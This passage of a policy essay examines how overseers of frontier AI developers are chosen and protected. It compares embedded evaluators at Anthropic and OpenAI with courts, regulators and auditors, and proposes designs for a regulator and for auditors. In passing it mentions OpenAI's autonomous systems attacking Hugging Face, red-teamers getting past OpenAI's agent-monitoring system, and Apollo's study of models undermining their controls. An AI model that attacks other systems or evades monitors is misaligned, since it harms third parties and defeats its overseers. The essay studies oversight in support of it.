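METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The $10 million is at most about a seventh of that, so METR could survive without it. It would help to know which of the other donors own shares in AI companies. The free tokens seem a smaller problem, because METR can't pay salaries with them, but they don't fit easily with Anthropic's rule against operational dependence.

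METR has responded to such doubts by disclosing its ties to the companies and the terms of its access, and by saying when a company has redacted something. This lets readers decide how much to trust METR, but it doesn't weaken the ties.

The last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR would not lose fees, as a paid auditor would, but it would lose the information that makes its work valuable, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Expelling METR would also harm Anthropic, which has made its openness to evaluators very public. Refusing occasional requests would be easier, and the terms of the November assessment allowed Anthropic to do so, although METR got more than it had expected.

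### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The public had just learned how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

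OpenAI knew from experience that at least one of these organisations would find faults. In October METR had published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses.

The agreements with Apollo and Transluce can be compared with Anthropic's October terms for METR.

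| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo Research | OpenAI: Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Set by an agreed scope | Selected models, tests and records |
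| Redaction | Fixed categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None announced, and no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for Transluce's work. Transluce can read the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) of at least one internal model, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

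The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. OpenAI's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers get it, and some models never go on sale. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving people, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, because the committee will receive the unredacted findings. The committee sits above OpenAI's management but is still part of OpenAI's structure. Mowshowitz wants Congress, which is more independent, to subpoena Anthropic's redacted evidence.

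A short delay can be reasonable, for example if an assessor has found a way to defeat a monitoring system and OpenAI needs time to repair it. But when new models appear every few months, an eight-week delay could keep a warning secret for much of the time people are using the model. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent this without exposing a weakness the company is still repairing.

Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These details come from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*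 (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

The Hugging Face attack shows why these limits matter. As Duball noted, the New York Times reported, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have come across those warnings. If the assessor had to tell the company about each new contact, worried employees would have been less likely to speak, and the assessor might never have heard the warnings.

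A dispute over scope followed within three weeks. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plan for six people to study whether training encourages models to undermine their controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

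Outsiders can't yet tell which account of the agreement is right. But the dispute shows that a company can weaken an assessment without dismissing the evaluator or censoring its report. If the company interprets the scope narrowly, the evaluator has little to report. Apollo could complain because it had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right may matter as much as the right to publish findings.

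In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and picked credible organisations. He also thought it fell short of Altman's promise, and both judgments seem fair.

### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have also linked their evaluators to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Duball describes its main contents, which amount to four commitments:

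1. Technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned.
2. Staff inside the company with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.
3. Assessment by independent outsiders.
4. A review of the company's progress by an independent committee of its board.

The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to set up the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the first board committee review.

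Each company hires its own auditor, which needs no licence, unlike the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act. The White House has set no date by which an audit must be finished, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Each company also writes the standards that its auditor would check against, and these aren't due until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. A company with modest standards could pass its audit more easily than one with difficult standards.

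The accord carries no penalties. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball pointed out that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers and might treat a broken safety promise as deception.

Ignoring the task force could still be risky for a company, even without a formal penalty. The administration showed in June that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market with a letter, and its agencies buy AI from several of the signatories. But officials can apply this kind of pressure to one company and spare another without giving reasons. The accord also doesn't require an auditor who finds a serious fault to tell Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the task force, or any of his three vice-chairs from the administration.

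Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". It could become a useful one if the companies published their auditors' names, terms and reports, as METR and Transluce have partly done. Otherwise, outsiders will know only that each of the six companies has hired an auditor.

### Trustees and board committees

The accord also lets each company decide what makes a board committee independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to make the whole board more independent by giving people without a financial stake some control over it.

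Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares for themselves but hold a special class of stock designed to let them elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors after consulting the company. Investors therefore can't simply replace a trustee they dislike. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust's independence depends partly on the shareholders it is supposed to restrain.

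At OpenAI, the non-profit Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the Foundation's board chooses its own members. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, nearly all of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, so they would often be reviewing their own decisions. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee was an exception.

In November 2023, under an earlier version of OpenAI's structure, the non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The directors had full legal independence, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors. They had also said very little about their reasons, which made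 it hard for outsiders to support them.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end in January, and the Safety and Security Committee will then receive findings about internal models that Transluce may not publish. If the findings are bad, the committee will have to decide whether to act on evidence that nobody outside OpenAI and Transluce can see.

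## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to AI

Every way of choosing overseers has failed somewhere, often because someone could keep a seat empty, end an overseer's term early or take away their duties.

| Overseer | Who selects | Term and renewal | Removal | Who pays | Failure seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's judicial council | Parliament, by three-fifths | Five years, all seats at once | For cause | State | More than five years without new members |
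| Germany's Constitutional Court | Each chamber of parliament, by two-thirds | 12 years, not renewable | For cause, with the Court's consent | State | One nomination collapsed in 2025 |
| Poland's judicial council, 2018–2026 | Mostly the lower house, by absolute majority if three-fifths fails | Four years, renewable | Parliament had ended the previous members' terms by law | State | Courts found that it was not independent |
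| Judges in England and Wales | A commission with a lay chair | Until retirement | Senior judges only by Parliament | State | Too few strong applicants |
| Senior judges in India | The most senior judges | Until retirement | By Parliament, for cause | State | Long vacancies and secrecy |
| Senior judges in Pakistan, 2010–2024 | A commission with a majority of judges | Until retirement | By a council of judges, for cause | State | Politicians took back control |
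| Judges in most American states | Voters, sometimes after a governor's first choice | Renewable terms | By voters | State, with donors funding campaigns | Harsher sentences before elections in some states |
| Mexico's Supreme Court since 2025 | Voters | 12 years, not renewable | By Congress | State | All nine winners were on lists that people from the ruling party handed out |
| US Federal Trade Commission | President and Senate | Seven years, renewable | For cause until 2026, now at will | Mostly Congress | The president dismissed the other party's members |
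| US Comptroller General | President and Senate | 15 years, not renewable | By Congress, for cause | Congress | No power to punish violations |
| US audit board (PCAOB) | Securities and Exchange Commission | Five years | At will since 2010 | Levy on listed companies and brokers | New SEC leaders replaced most members three times |
| Gujarat's factory auditors before the reform | The factory | At most three years in a row | The factory could hire someone else | The factory | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
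| Head of the EU's AI Office | European Commission | No protected term | The Commission can transfer the head | EU budget | None so far |
| Director of the US AI testing centre | Commerce Secretary | No fixed term | At will | Congress | Two directors left within four months |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Ongoing | Anthropic can end access | Donors | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

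The state pays the judges in all these countries, so comparing courts can't show what happens when the party being overseen pays its overseer. The evidence on that comes from auditors and, less directly, from American judges who need campaign donors.

Governments also gained control of courts and regulators in different ways. Judges are hard to dismiss, so the governments of Poland, Pakistan and Mexico changed the rules on who chooses them. President Trump and the leaders of the SEC dismissed regulators instead. Poland's ruling party needed only an ordinary law to change the rules, whereas Germany protects its court's structure in the constitution. But the governments of Pakistan and Mexico got enough votes to amend their constitutions, so even that protection fails against a large enough coalition. The British and American AI testing bodies have less protection than any of these courts,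 because a minister can reorganise them without a new law.

### What comparisons across countries have found

Case studies can mislead because people tend to study places where something went wrong. Researchers have therefore compared many countries and mostly found that legal protections achieve less than their drafters hoped.

Garoupa and Ginsburg (2008), in *Guarding the Guardians*, collected data on judicial councils in 121 countries. They estimated that more than 60% of all countries had a council, up from 10% thirty years earlier, partly because the World Bank and other donors recommended them. They scored each council's powers, calculated the share of its members who were judges, and compared both with four measures of the independence or quality of the country's courts. Neither the council's powers nor its share of judges made a statistically significant difference once they controlled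 for national income and type of legal system. Of the countries that seemed to have adopted a council after 1996, 39 had a lower World Bank rule-of-law rating by 2005 and 27 had a higher one.

These results don't prove that councils are useless, because the researchers had data on both council powers and actual independence for only 46 countries, and a sample that small can easily miss a moderate effect. But the study weakens the case for the common advice that judges should always hold a majority. The researchers also point out that even a minority of judges can dominate a council, because the other members rely on them for information. Laypeople on a board that oversees AI developers would have the same problem if they got most of their information from the developers.

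Melton and Ginsburg later found, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter*, that the only legal protections that made judges more independent in practice were the rules on selecting and removing them, and that these rules work in combination. This makes sense, because a judge chosen by a neutral panel still has a reason to please a minister who can dismiss her, and a judge nobody can dismiss may already have been the minister's friend when she was appointed. The effect was strongest in authoritarian countries and where other institutions could check the executive.

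Over the long run, the link between judges' legal and actual independence is positive but small. Hayo and Voigt's *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, which covers up to 87 countries for as long as 61 years, found that the link came mainly from countries outside the OECD. *Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence*, a book chapter that reviews this research, also cites two studies that found a weak negative link. *Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt, 2021), a separate study covering 1950 to 2018, found that judges very often had less independence in practice than in law. The gap was smaller in countries with more democracy, a freer press and more institutions able to block a change of policy, and larger in corrupt countries.

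### Allies in independent agencies

Governments may choose appointees more carefully when those appointees will have strong legal protection. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. It counted appointees as government allies if, for example, they had held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate or worked for its politicians.

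Government allies made up 14% of appointees in the fifth of agencies with the least legal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. After allowing for differences between countries, the size and age of the agency and several other factors, the estimated chance that an appointee was an ally rose from 3% at the bottom of the independence scale to 26% at the top. The odds were also nearly three times as high for an agency's chief executive as for its other senior posts. Ministers may have more reason to want an ally in charge of an agency when they can't give it orders.

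The finding has limits, partly because a party member can still be a fair regulator. Half of the 18 Austrian appointees were government allies, but none of the 53 in Denmark and Finland were, so a country's political habits matter a great deal. An agency also scores higher on the independence scale if parliament, rather than a minister, appoints its head, and parliaments may simply prefer people with a background in politics.

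Legal protection helped appointees stay in office. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, found that the heads of more independent agencies left office less often and were less vulnerable to a change of government. Ennser-Jedenastik, in *Credibility vs. Control*, found that strong legal independence protected agency heads with ties to the opposition. Protection from removal therefore seems to work, but it also makes the power to appoint more valuable. A law that secures an AI regulator's job without limiting who can get it may only protect a government's ally from the next government.

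### Why it is hard to isolate causes

A country where politicians interfere with judges has more reason to pass laws against interference, so strong laws and weak courts can appear together even if the laws help. Garoupa and Ginsburg cite a survey of five Central American countries in which people in countries with a judicial council thought it had harmed independence, while people in countries without one thought a council would improve it. The countries with councils may have happened to get bad ones, or may have had worse courts to begin with.

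Independence is also hard to measure. Countries with powerful councils scored higher than others on a scale based on the US State Department's human rights reports, but the officials who wrote those reports may have treated the council itself as a sign of independence. The advantage disappeared on a scale based on events such as dismissals of judges and rulings that governments ignored.

Countries also tend to change several rules at once, as Poland did in 2017, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. Mehmood's study of Pakistani judges and the Gujarat audit experiment avoided most of these problems, because retirement dates in the first and a lottery in the second determined who came under the new rules. Both studies give much better evidence of cause, but each covers only one place. AI regulators are still too few and too new for either kind of study.

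### How many seats one government fills

The effect of staggered terms is easier to predict. Suppose a board has m seats, each with a term of T years, and the terms end at even intervals. One seat falls vacant every T / m years, so someone who holds the appointment power for t years fills about m × t / T seats, up to m.

| Seats and terms | Filled in four years | Filled in eight years | Longest wait to fill a majority |
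|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, five years | 4 | All 5 | 3 years |
| Five seats, seven years (like the Federal Trade Commission) | About 3 | All 5 | 4.2 years |
| Five seats, ten years | 2 | 4 | 6 years |
| Seven seats, 14 years (like the Federal Reserve) | 2 | 4 | 8 years |

The share of seats that one appointer fills is t / T, the appointer's years in office divided by the length of a member's term, so adding seats doesn't reduce it. A president who serves four years will fill less than half the seats only if members' terms are longer than eight years. For a president who serves eight years, terms must be longer than 16 years.

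Staggering also achieves little when terms are short. Poland's parliament chooses 15 council members for four years, the length of its own term. If the members' terms were staggered, a new majority would have to wait about two years to control most of the 15 seats, but it would still fill them all before the next election. At OpenAI in 2024, the members of the Safety Advisory Group rotated every year, according to Caputo, so the chief executive could replace the whole group within a year. Yearly rotation also left members little time to learn from experience.

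Resignations can undo much of the protection that long, staggered terms provide. If members of the seven-seat board stay for an average of seven years instead of 14, and each successor starts a new full term, a four-year president fills four seats instead of two. At the Federal Reserve, a successor serves only the rest of the original term. This keeps the scheduled vacancies evenly spaced, but the president still gets an extra appointment with each resignation. Two scheduled vacancies and two resignations would let a one-term president appoint a majority. Members can also time their departure so that a president they like picks their successor.

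A president who can dismiss members at will can remove them all on the first day. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the formula therefore applies to American regulators only while the president chooses not to do so.

Long terms also have a particular drawback in AI because the field changes quickly. Someone who joined a board for a 14-year term in December 2012 would be finishing it this month, and when they started, few people outside universities had heard of deep learning.

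### Where the comparison with courts fails

Judges and AI overseers have similar reasons to please whoever can dismiss or reappoint them, so the evidence on removal and reappointment probably carries over. Other parts of the comparison are weaker.

Thousands of experienced lawyers in a large country could become judges, and most have never worked for the government. Far fewer people can test a frontier model, and many of them learned how while working for a developer. After OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023, almost half of its safety researchers left within a year, according to Caputo. Some of the best candidates for an oversight job are therefore former employees, who may still own shares, have friends at the company or hold a grudge against it. It is better to make them sell their shares and wait a year or two before examining their former employer than to ban them all.

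In court, both sides normally see the same evidence, the judge publishes reasons, and a higher court can correct mistakes. An AI evaluator gets most of the evidence from one company, and there is no opposing side to challenge it. Much of the evidence also has to stay secret, so outsiders can't check the evaluator's conclusion as they could a court's judgment.

Other dangerous industries are a better guide. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves when information was sensitive, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and outsiders could get hurt. In aviation, the government helps design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors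 collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors. The study describes how countries divide the work but doesn't measure which divisions prevent accidents. Still, frontier AI looks much more like aviation than radio devices on all four points.

Another difference is that judges rarely have to worry about access, since a litigant can't dismiss them. A developer, however, can end a voluntary evaluation or interpret its scope so narrowly that it covers little. Job security does much less to support oversight if the overseer has nothing to examine. Any AI oversight body therefore needs a legal right of access.

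Delay also does more harm in AI oversight than on a court. If a court seat stays empty for six months, the other judges can usually hear the cases, but in that time an AI developer may release two new models. Germany's rule that lets the other chamber elect a judge takes about half a year to apply, which would be too slow for an AI regulator with only a few members.

### A design for a regulator

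Suppose a country wants a five-member commission that can set safety standards, license auditors and halt a dangerous model. These rules draw on what went wrong elsewhere:

| Rule | Case behind it | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed panel proposes three people, the government picks one and parliament confirms the choice by simple majority | Missouri's judges | A loyal but unqualified choice | The panel may favour people like its own members |
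| Members serve single ten-year terms, one ending every two years | Germany's Constitutional Court | One government filling most seats, and members hoping for a second term | Members' knowledge of AI goes out of date |
| The government can remove a member only for listed reasons, and only after a court agrees | Jan Grzęda in Poland, who had no court to turn to | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | A poor regulator is hard to replace |
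| After a deadline, the head of the national audit office picks one of the panel's three candidates | Spain's judicial council, which had no tie-breaker | A government or parliament that prefers an empty seat | An unelected official sometimes chooses a regulator |
| A levy on developers, which the law fixes for five years, pays for the commission | The US audit board | Budget cuts as a punishment | Parliament can't quickly cut a wasteful budget |
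| Former members get paid for two years, during which they can't work for a developer | Credit analysts who inflated the ratings of future employers | Favours for the next employer | It is expensive and puts off some good candidates |

If a term ends on 1 January, the panel would send its names by 1 September, the government would choose by 1 October and parliament would vote by 1 December. If no one had been appointed by 1 January, the head of the audit office would have two weeks to fill the seat. Neither the government nor parliament would gain much by waiting, because the audit office would have to choose from the same three people. After an unexpected resignation, the seat could be empty for several months, so three members should be enough for the commission to act.

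A two-thirds vote in parliament would give the opposition more say, but German parties make that rule work partly through an old custom of sharing seats. A new regulator would start without such a custom, and Spain shows how badly a supermajority rule can work without one. With a simple majority, a ruling party may control both the government's choice and parliament's vote, so the panel and the long terms have to provide most of the protection.

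The highest court, the audit office and the national academy of sciences could each name two members of the panel, and those six could choose a seventh as chair. No member should own shares in a developer or have worked for one recently. The two members named by the academy might still be friendly with people in the industry, which is one reason not to fill the whole panel with experts.

### What American law rules out

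The US Congress could adopt only part of this design, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could almost certainly dismiss the commissioners at will before their ten-year terms ended.

Using the substitute appointer would also be unlawful. The Constitution requires the president to nominate senior officers and the Senate to confirm them, so Congress can't let the head of the audit office choose a commissioner. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let congressional leaders choose some members of the Federal Election Commission. A panel's list could therefore only be advisory. The levy and the ban on working for developers would probably be lawful.

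Congress can get more of the protection by splitting oversight between two offices. A regulator in the Commerce Department would issue the orders, and the president could dismiss its head. A separate office, working for Congress like the Government Accountability Office, would test models and publish the results. Its head could serve a single ten-year term, which only Congress could end early.

A substitute appointer would probably be lawful for this office. The 1976 ruling accepted that congressional appointees may investigate and report, and congressional leaders already choose the director of the Congressional Budget Office. Congress could let its leaders from both parties pick the head of the testing office, and let the Comptroller General choose from a shortlist if those leaders don't agree within 60 days.

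The drawback is that the people with secure jobs couldn't stop a dangerous model. Congress could require the regulator to announce its response within two weeks whenever the testing office reported a serious danger. American agencies already have to answer the Government Accountability Office's recommendations in writing. A regulator that wanted to protect a company could still refuse to act, but it would have to give its reasons publicly while the danger was still in the news.

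### A design for auditors

Private auditors could check developers' safety practices and security, and run tests that only require prompting a model. Government staff would run tests that need classified information or access to a model's internal workings. Stein and colleagues recommend roughly this division, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the government's share of the work, as in nuclear safety.

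To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, the regulator would license auditors and assign them for three years by a lottery like Gujarat's. With five developers and five auditors, every auditor would have work, so none would go bankrupt through bad luck. The drawback is that a developer would have to show its secrets to an organisation it didn't choose, though it could reject one that also worked for a competitor.

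A common fund would pay each auditor a flat fee that covered the full cost of the work, since some of Gujarat's underpaid auditors had skipped measurements. Because a flat fee doesn't reward careful work, a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If that team noticed half of the false results it rechecked, each false result would have a 10% chance of discovery, and an auditor that falsified ten would have about a 65% chance of being caught. But these checks would let more people see sensitive material. Two honest teams can also get different results from the same model, so an auditor shouldn't lose its licence over one mismatch.

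The law would list the records, models and staff that an auditor could see, and the regulator would settle any dispute within a week. Apollo's disagreement with OpenAI over the scope of Apollo's assessment shows why a contract with the developer isn't enough. This rule would increase the risk of leaks, so auditors would need security checks, which would take time and exclude some capable people.

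Each report would go to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and the regulator would decide what to remove from the public version. Anthropic made that decision itself for METR's November assessment, and readers had to take much of the evidence on trust. A regulator might also remove too much, especially if the report showed that the regulator had ignored a warning. Auditors should therefore keep the right, which METR now has at Anthropic, to say publicly whether a redaction was justified.

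Congress could enact most of these rules, as long as the auditors only examined and reported. The law would also need a way to start the system if the regulator licensed nobody, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed it to do. In another country, the audit office could issue licences if the regulator missed a deadline. In the United States, an office that works for Congress can't issue licences, but the law could treat any organisation that met its written criteria as licensed until the regulator had approved at least three.

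In the American version, an official whom the president can dismiss would still control the licences. That official could revoke the licence of an auditor whose findings embarrassed the White House or a friendly company. But the auditor could challenge the revocation in court, whereas a dismissed commissioner now has little hope of winning such a challenge.
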